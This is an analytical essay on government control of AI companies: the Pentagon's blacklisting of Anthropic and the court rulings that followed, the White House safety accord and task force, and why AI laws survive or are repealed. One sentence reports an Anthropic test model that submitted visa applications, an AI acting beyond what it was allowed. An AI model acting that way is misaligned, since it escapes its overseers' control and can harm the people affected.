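Elected governments also give AI companies orders. In late March 2023, before China had published a draft of its rules on generative AI, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The regulator was enforcing a general privacy law. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. The United States has gone further since 2025. It has no national AI law to enforce, so officials have steered individual companies through contracts, licences, shareholdings and requests.

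### Where the power comes from

A government, like any customer, can stop buying from a company. The American government can also bar its contractors from using that company's products on government work. Two statutes, from 2010 and 2018, give the Pentagon this power over any supplier it considers a *supply chain risk*, meaning a danger that someone will tamper with a product the government relies on.

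Export controls affect even companies that sell little to the government. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a product by writing privately to its maker, without publishing a rule. It did this in April 2025 with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Three months later officials promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Companies that will need more licences have little reason to challenge such a deal in court, but many lawyers doubted that it was legal, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids fees for licence applications.

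The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, although a company may decline an order for something it doesn't supply. The act also lets officials demand information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked that executive order on his first day back in office.

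Other democracies have emergency laws too. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to issue an order letting it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order seven weeks later, after China had restricted exports of the company's chips.

A government can also become a shareholder. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past ties to Chinese companies. Fifteen days later Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion, all from grants the company had already won but not yet received. Tan kept his job. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has less formal say at Intel than the Chinese state gained with a 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary. Intel makes chips, and the stake gives officials no direct power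 over the release of AI models.

### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was on good terms with Anthropic until late 2025. The company had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

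That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use its model Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

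On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Hegseth said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too risky to use and too important to do without.

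Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within days the Treasury and several other agencies cut off access to Claude.

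Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who warned against depending on a model "controlled by a hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under both statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. The dates below for the appeals case come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

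| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose tampering counts** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "manipulate" a system |
| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| **Early ruling** | The judge suspended the designation on 26 March | The judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
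| **Main ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| **Latest known position** | Designation set aside | Designation in force, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. In April they were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that they were still trying to adopt it in May while defending the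 designation in court.

The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its campaign for AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought the law covered deliberate deception rather than "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

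Outside groups disagreed about the case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that the Pentagon cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the appeals ruling turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors.

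The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them. Lin held that the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic was illegal, and her decision was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The appeals case was still open in mid-November, and further appeals could take years.

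Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but by September it was planning a share sale that could value it at more than $2 trillion. A smaller company with mostly government customers would have found it much harder to refuse.

The dispute also shows that direct control does not necessarily limit AI. The government used its power to try to remove two limits a company had placed on its own product.

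### From voluntary tests to delayed releases

The American practice of reviewing models before release grew out of the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model with serious hacking skills, before letting anyone outside the company use it, although no law required Anthropic to tell them. It then offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work.

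In his order of 2 June, Trump disclaimed any power to license models, but OpenAI restricted a release later that month at the administration's request. A White House official has denied that the administration approves releases. Hashim and colleagues note, however, that Senator Adam Schiff's bill to require approval before release would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

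The White House did not publish the testing framework it finished in August, so outsiders can't tell which test results would delay a release, who decides, or whether every company faces the same tests. A developer may learn only how officials assess its own model, so it would struggle to prove unequal treatment if officials were harsher on it than on another developer.

### The accord and the task force

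On 29 September, the same day that six companies signed the White House accord, Trump signed an executive order that mostly concerned vocabulary. It directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In the one-page accord, which dealt with safety, the companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so the signatories did not rule out stricter rules.

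In early October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that no statute gives the task force any authority.

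At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders had nevertheless warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, is now a vice chair and is building the system companies will use to report such incidents.

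The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to a timetable with the task force. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives these dates.

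Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, found no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for finishing an audit. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" where the controls are supposed to monitor models' behaviour. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined any models.

Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which Clayton oversaw as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. It can fine or expel brokers, and most can't legally do business with the public unless they belong to it. But a statute gives it that power. If AI companies created a similar body by agreement, a member that disliked a ruling could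 leave.

### What happens to a company that refuses?

American officials ask AI companies for several things, and the legal force behind each request differs:

| What officials ask for | Is it legally binding? | What could follow a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, safety teams and board reviews | No | Public criticism, with no penalty in the accord |
| A delay or restriction on a new model | No, under the June order | Nothing in the order, but officials could apply pressure through contracts or licences |
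| Permission for all lawful military uses | Only as a condition of Pentagon contracts | Loss of contracts and exclusion as a supply chain risk |
| No unlicensed sales of controlled chips abroad | Yes | Fines, prison or loss of export rights |

Under the June order, a company that refuses a review may still release its model, but in practice it has to consider how else the government could respond. Hegseth's threats to Anthropic showed developers how quickly officials can turn a disagreement over one contract into an attempt to cut a company off from thousands of customers. Because nobody has published a penalty for refusing a review, a cautious executive may fear a punishment worse than a fine.

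Fear may not be the only reason companies cooperate. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing its appeal, but it had been asking for stronger government oversight for months. Companies may also accept informal reviews because they hope to avoid stricter laws.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public and has punished companies for breaking published privacy promises. A company that announced an audit and never carried it out might face a similar case. Another vice chair of the task force, Andrew Ferguson, became head of the commission in 2025, so he should know about this option.

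### Speed against public rules

Officials can make requests of AI companies much faster than legislators can pass a law. OpenAI restricted its model 24 days after Trump signed the June order, while California took a year to get from the veto of its first frontier AI bill to SB 53. Officials can also change a test as soon as models gain a new ability, without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

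Intelligence agencies also know things that a public regulator might not. They can compare a model's hacking skills with the methods of foreign attackers, and test it against weaknesses that they can't safely reveal. This is a good reason for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding how long a review may take, who decides or how a company can appeal, since none of that would help an attacker.

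Without public rules, it is hard to rule out favouritism. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Amodei told employees that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. A third vice chair of the task force, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. None of this proves that officials favour anyone, and the administration asked OpenAI to restrict a model in June despite the company's good relations with the Pentagon.

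The risk that officials will use these powers against critics is better documented, because Lin found that they had done so. The appeals judges disagreed about the motive, but even under their reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon can blacklist a company that openly enforces its own safety restrictions. This may discourage other developers from having such restrictions.

Direct control is also easy to reverse. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement with a signature, and the next president could end the current reviews just by no longer asking for them. Trump's administration changed its own policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months.

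These methods can suit an elected leader who wants growth. A private request to one company is much easier to reconcile with Trump's promise never to stifle AI than a public law blocking new models, and it gives the industry's campaign groups no bill to fight. Elected politicians may avoid announcing limits, as the common argument holds, but that argument leaves out the limits they impose without an announcement.

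### How does this compare with China?

American and Chinese officials both put pressure on individual companies, but their methods differ:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Voluntary reviews, backed by procurement, export and emergency laws that Congress wrote for other purposes | Published rules on public AI services, broad security laws and informal party influence |
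| **Court review** | Companies can sue and sometimes win, but judges often defer on national security | Companies have little hope of stopping a regulator in court |
| **Publicity** | An unpublished testing framework, but lawsuits can expose officials' emails | Published content tests, but many instructions remain private |
| **Purpose** | Preventing cyberattacks, securing military access and keeping advanced chips from rivals | Controlling content and keeping skilled people and technology in the country |

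China has a clearer legal basis than the United States for checking AI products before launch. Chinese companies are subject to a public rule that requires security assessments of chatbots, while the United States has no public equivalent for the reviews that can delay an American developer's model. But China's published tests mostly concern content, not dangerous abilities such as hacking.

American courts offer protection that Chinese companies lack. Anthropic won a temporary order against one designation 17 days after suing, and the lawsuit made Michael's emails public. But Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review, and a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge. OpenAI would have had trouble suing over its restricted release in June.

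The United States and China differ more in their legal systems than in their aims. Both governments want to keep advanced technology from a rival and to use it themselves. The American reviews focus more on what a powerful model could do, while Chinese officials have intervened more forcefully over content and ownership. Like Ant in China, Anthropic faced sudden government action soon after its leader publicly disagreed with officials. But Jack Ma withdrew from public life for months and gave up control of Ant. Amodei still runs Anthropic, beat the government in one of two courts, and signed the accord at the White House seven months after Trump had promised never to do business with the company again.

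## What makes a limit on AI companies last?

A law is harder to drop than a private request to a company, but legislators can still undo or delay it. The EU, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Economists and political scientists have long studied why governments abandon policies they sincerely supported, and what prevents it.

### Why sincere promises fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that doesn't want people to live there announces that it will never build flood defences. But people can see that once enough families have moved in, protecting them will be the better policy, so they build houses and the government pays for the defences it had ruled out. The government's policy is time inconsistent because it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one when the time comes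 to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best policy afresh each time.

A promise to block any AI model that fails a safety test runs into the same difficulty. By the time a model fails, its developer has spent heavily on training it, customers are waiting, and a foreign rival may be close to releasing something similar. An exception can look reasonable in that one case, but developers who expect exceptions have less reason to build models that pass. A rule that nobody could waive would deter them better, but it would also keep a harmless model off the market whenever the test wrongly failed one.

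### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a leader's hold on office affects the decision to keep a rule. Suppose a rule on AI companies costs 6 in lost growth this year and prevents harm worth 10 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now. Preventing the harm is therefore worth 9 to society now, more than the cost of 6, so the government should keep the rule.

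Now suppose the leader cares about next year's benefit only if still in office. If p is the chance of staying, and w is the weight the leader gives to harm suffered by the public, the leader values the rule at

0.9 × p × w × 10.

| | Chance of staying (p) | Weight on the public's harm (w) | Value of the rule | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elected leader** | 50% | 1 | 4.5 | Repeals it, unless repeal costs more than 1.5 |
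| **Secure ruler** | 95% | 1 | 8.55 | Keeps it |
| **Secure ruler who half ignores the public** | 95% | 0.5 | 4.275 | Repeals it, unless repeal costs more than 1.725 |

A leader who gives full weight to harm to the public keeps the rule if the chance of staying in office is above two-thirds. This is the best argument that directing states can sustain limits better than democracies. But a ruler might give the harm less weight because the people who suffer it can't vote, or because the state owns part of the industry. At half weight, even a ruler who was certain to stay would value the rule at only 4.5. If nobody else has to agree, the ruler can easily repeal the rule and will do so. China's easing of its technology campaign after 2022 shows that a leader's long tenure doesn't guarantee that costly limits will last.

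The elected leader may still keep the rule. A repeal could easily cost more than 1.5 if it has to pass two chambers, survive a lawsuit and overcome opposition from angry voters. Leaders may also care what happens after they leave. If the leader gave next year's benefit half weight even when out of office, the rule would be worth 6.75, more than it costs.

Whether a limit lasts also depends on how much of its cost companies have already paid. If half of the 6 is a one-off expense, such as building a testing laboratory, repealing the rule afterwards saves only 3. The elected leader would then keep the rule even if nothing else prevented repeal.

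### Who can stop a repeal?

Constraints on a ruler can make the ruler's promises more believable. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings had forced people to lend them money and failed to repay some of it. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697 because people were willing to lend. The government paid 14% interest on a loan in 1693 but only about 3% by the 1730s.

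David Stasavage has since argued that Parliament's powers were not enough by themselves. Borrowing was cheaper when the Whigs, the party closest to the lenders, were in control. England's lenders were rich, organised and well represented, but the people a limit on AI would protect are mostly members of the public who don't follow the issue. AI companies are more like the lenders, so constraints on government may do more to protect companies from new limits than to protect the public from the repeal of existing ones.

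In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that laws are harder to change when there are more *veto players*, the people or bodies who must agree to a change, and when their aims are further apart. His earlier study of western Europe found that coalitions of parties with very different views passed fewer important labour laws. In the United States, a bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

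Veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a law can change, protect whatever is already in place, including the absence of a law. Suppose each has an even chance every year of agreeing to a change, independently of the others. A president who can act alone adopts a limit after two years on average and drops it after another two. If three bodies must agree, the chance of a change is 12.5% a year, so the country waits eight years on average for a limit and then keeps it for eight. In the long run, both countries have a limit half the time. But four years after starting with none, the country with three veto players has only a 34% chance of having one, compared with 50% where the president acts alone. If the worst dangers of AI arrive within those four years, it will matter little that a later law would have been hard to repeal.

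### Reforms that gain defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik traced what happened to several American reforms after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Both parties supported it, but Congress soon began adding new breaks because the same committees still wrote tax law and still met the same lobbyists. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, lasted better. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines reorganised their routes around competition, so little of the old system was soon left to restore.

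Patashnik found a similar effect for a limit on pollution. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits. A company that had installed cleaner equipment could sell its spare permits, and it would lose that income if Congress scrapped the cap.

A reform is therefore more likely to last if it changes who holds power and leads people to invest in the new arrangement. An AI law could do this by requiring independent audits. Auditors would hire staff and win clients, which would give them good reason to oppose repeal. But they might defend the audit requirement more strongly than the quality of the audits.

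Companies can't get used to a law before it takes effect. If its first duties begin long after it passes, opponents also have time to organise before anyone has seen any benefit.

### What has happened to American limits

The United States has tried several kinds of AI limit since 2023, and their fates differ widely.

| Measure | Instrument | Date | What changed | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
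| **Biden's reporting duty** | Executive order | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No |
| **Colorado's AI Act** | State statute | May 2024 | Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 | No, and it never took effect |
| **California's SB 1047** | State bill | September 2024 | The governor vetoed it | It never became law |
| **California's SB 53** | State statute | September 2025 | It took effect in January 2026 | Yes |
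| **New York's RAISE Act** | State statute | December 2025 | Amendments in March 2026 cut penalties and created a new office | Yes, in a weaker form, starting in January 2027 |
| **Federal ban on state AI laws** | Clause in a budget bill | July 2025 | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | The ban failed, so state laws survived |

Biden's order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a requirement that lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Trump took office. A final regulation would have taken longer to remove, because the department would normally have had to publish a proposal and invite comments first.

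The government soon wanted such information again. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump officials who had dismissed national security worries about AI changed their position after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. But they had to rely on companies' cooperation for the information. The order's definition remained in use after the order ended. California adopted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, and members of Congress have since used it too.

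California had tried to go further with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and let the state's attorney general sue over severe harm. Both chambers passed it easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote, though they hadn't overridden any governor in more than forty years. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI. Newsom gave a different reason, and appointed a group of experts whose report favoured disclosure. The veto let one official both delay the law and weaken it.

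SB 53 also requires a state department to assess each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department can't make those changes itself, so the law will become outdated if legislators ignore its advice.

### Colorado's two-year wait

Colorado's law applied to far more businesses than SB 53 does. It required companies that made or used high-risk AI, such as systems for choosing employees or approving loans, to take care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but expressed reservations, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session later that year, partly to amend the law, and legislators delayed its start to June 2026.

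xAI then sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until the state had either amended it or written detailed rules, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Weeks later, before the law had taken effect, legislators replaced it. The new version, which starts in January 2027, covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)).

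Attempts to amend the law began a year before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't explain them, though it may have hurried the legislators. Polis's wish to be re-elected can't explain them either, because term limits barred him from running for governor again. The new law had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so it wasn't simply a victory for one of them. Its sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 law.

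The first duties under California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, whereas Colorado's law gave businesses more than 20 months. Patashnik's work suggests that the long wait made Colorado's law easier to undo. But SB 53 also imposed lighter duties on fewer companies and had Anthropic's support, so it might have survived a longer wait.

New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify as a success or a failure. Governor Hochul objected that the version legislators passed lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The agreed amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But they also created an office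 in the state's financial regulator that can write and enforce rules. A well-run office could make the weaker law stricter over time without a new vote, but a hostile governor could also use the office to loosen it.

### Attempts to override the states

State laws have so far survived several federal attempts to override them. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but that margin overstates senators' support for state regulation, because Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with a colleague collapsed.

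By November, Republicans were seeking support for another override of state AI laws (Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025)). They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but left it out. On 11 December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the agencies had to persuade courts to do it. In Colorado, the threat of a ruling alone delayed enforcement.

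By June 2026 members of Congress were offering federal safety rules in exchange for an override of state laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because the override was too broad.

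The bargain did include larger potential fines. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the draft allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, while the states capped fines at $1 million to $3 million. A developer that failed to report an incident for 30 days could therefore have owed the federal government $30 million.

The July version, named the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the override to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the bill would override. Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the bill, but it stayed in committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925*).

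### Why Congress has passed nothing

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, require companies to take reasonable care and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Gold reported on 10 September that they might introduce it within a week (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but a day later described new disputes over how strict it should be (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

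The next week three senators were promoting AI bills of their own, and none could say when a vote might happen, even though Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had publicly called for the industry to slow down. Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Tsebelis's theory would predict this delay, because legislators with different aims may all want a law but still prefer no law to someone else's version.

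The proposed bills changed after the November elections. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main frontier AI bills in early December would override stronger state laws. Trahan had removed the override from the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte no longer formally sponsored it.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
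| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| **When a company may release a model** | Unless officials block it | Only after approval | If it meets federal standards and officials don't block it |
| **Main difference** | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast abilities may grow, and liability for harm to outsiders |

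Neglect would affect the three bills differently. If a future administration left the FRONTIER Act's office empty, nobody would block a model and releases would continue. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, nobody would be there to approve models, so companies would have to wait. Licensing is harder to weaken through inaction, though officials could still approve every model without looking closely. It also gives companies a much stronger reason to seek repeal.

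The SAFE AI Act would be the strictest. It would let officials require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set bounds, which Hashim and colleagues believe could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the act became law. If that happened in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Colorado's experience suggests that opponents would use the delay to try to weaken the act.

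All three bills need Trump's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. They also need support from some Republican senators to end debate. If a bill passes, the same obstacles will protect it from a later president who wants to repeal it.

### A new agency or private certifiers?

A law restrains companies only if officials enforce it, so who is in charge matters as much as how hard the law is to repeal.

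Callander wants Congress to give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes too powerful. Once the agency exists, it is hard to abolish or overrule because doing so takes large majorities in Congress. Several American agencies now have some authority over AI, so companies can look for the one that treats them best. Callander calls this venue shopping and thinks a clear decision about who is in charge would stop it. Congress could also choose what kind of experts run the agency.

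Callander's main example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. He asks how different finance might look if the bureau had existed before the financial crisis. The bureau's later history is less encouraging. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire its director at will. In February 2025 its acting head told staff to stop almost all their work, even though Congress hadn't repealed the law that created the bureau.

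The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered even less independence. It gave most powers to an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary, so a president could make enforcement stricter or looser by replacing one official. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill never mentioned CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests AI models, although the June draft had relied on it. The post expresses doubt that a new office would do better than CAISI, which had recently lost senior staff.

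The other danger is regulatory capture, which Callander admits is possible. An agency that oversees a few very rich companies may hire from them, rely on their expertise and come to share their views. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, later a White House adviser, argued against a single central regulator on practical and political grounds. He proposed that the government instead authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from some lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

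With several certifiers, a company can't weaken the whole system by winning over one. But a developer that chooses its own certifier may look for a lenient one, much as banks before 2008 could take their mortgage bonds to whichever agency would give them the best rating. Ball proposes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and the government could withdraw a certifier's authority, but that again depends on officials who are willing to act. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations have a similar weakness because developers would hire them, though the July version would have required Congress's auditor to report every year on their independence.

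Ball's system could be durable because companies would lose their protection from lawsuits if it ended, which gives them a reason to defend it. But a voluntary system can't restrain a developer that decides the protection isn't worth the trouble, and that developer may be the one that most needs restraint. A public agency with a legal duty to act is better for the most dangerous models, provided that outsiders can sue if it stops doing its job.

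The agency also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release restrains companies only to the extent that testers can keep up with new models. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

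### Limits that start by themselves

An automatic trigger is another way to deal with time inconsistency. Legislators decide in advance that a limit will apply if something measurable happens, such as a model passing a test of its ability to make biological weapons. They don't yet know which company the limit will hurt, and once it applies, its opponents need new legislation to remove it.

Congress has often backed out of such arrangements. A 1985 law threatened automatic spending cuts if the budget deficit exceeded yearly targets. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. A trigger makes backing out more visible and more difficult, but legislators can still do it if enough of them agree.

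Under a partial trigger in the July FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could then decide whether to restrict it. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. These expiry dates would have protected companies from the kind of open-ended punishment that Anthropic feared from the Pentagon, but they would also have let a limit lapse if officials lost interest.

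A threshold that triggers a law can become outdated even if nobody repeals it. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It let officials raise that threshold but mentioned no power to lower it. If developers needed only a quarter as much computation each year to get the same result, after three years they could match a model at the threshold with one sixty-fourth of the computation, and the bill would not cover the new model. Ball notes that many thresholds had already missed reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the initial stage. He recommends regulating whole companies rather than individual models, since companies change more slowly.

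### State laws and lawsuits as a backstop

A limit is harder to remove completely when several states have passed similar laws. If California, New York and Illinois each had a 20% chance of repealing its law, and the decisions were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. The decisions aren't fully independent, because the same companies lobby in every state. But a company that operates nationwide may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so one surviving law can still affect what companies do in other states.

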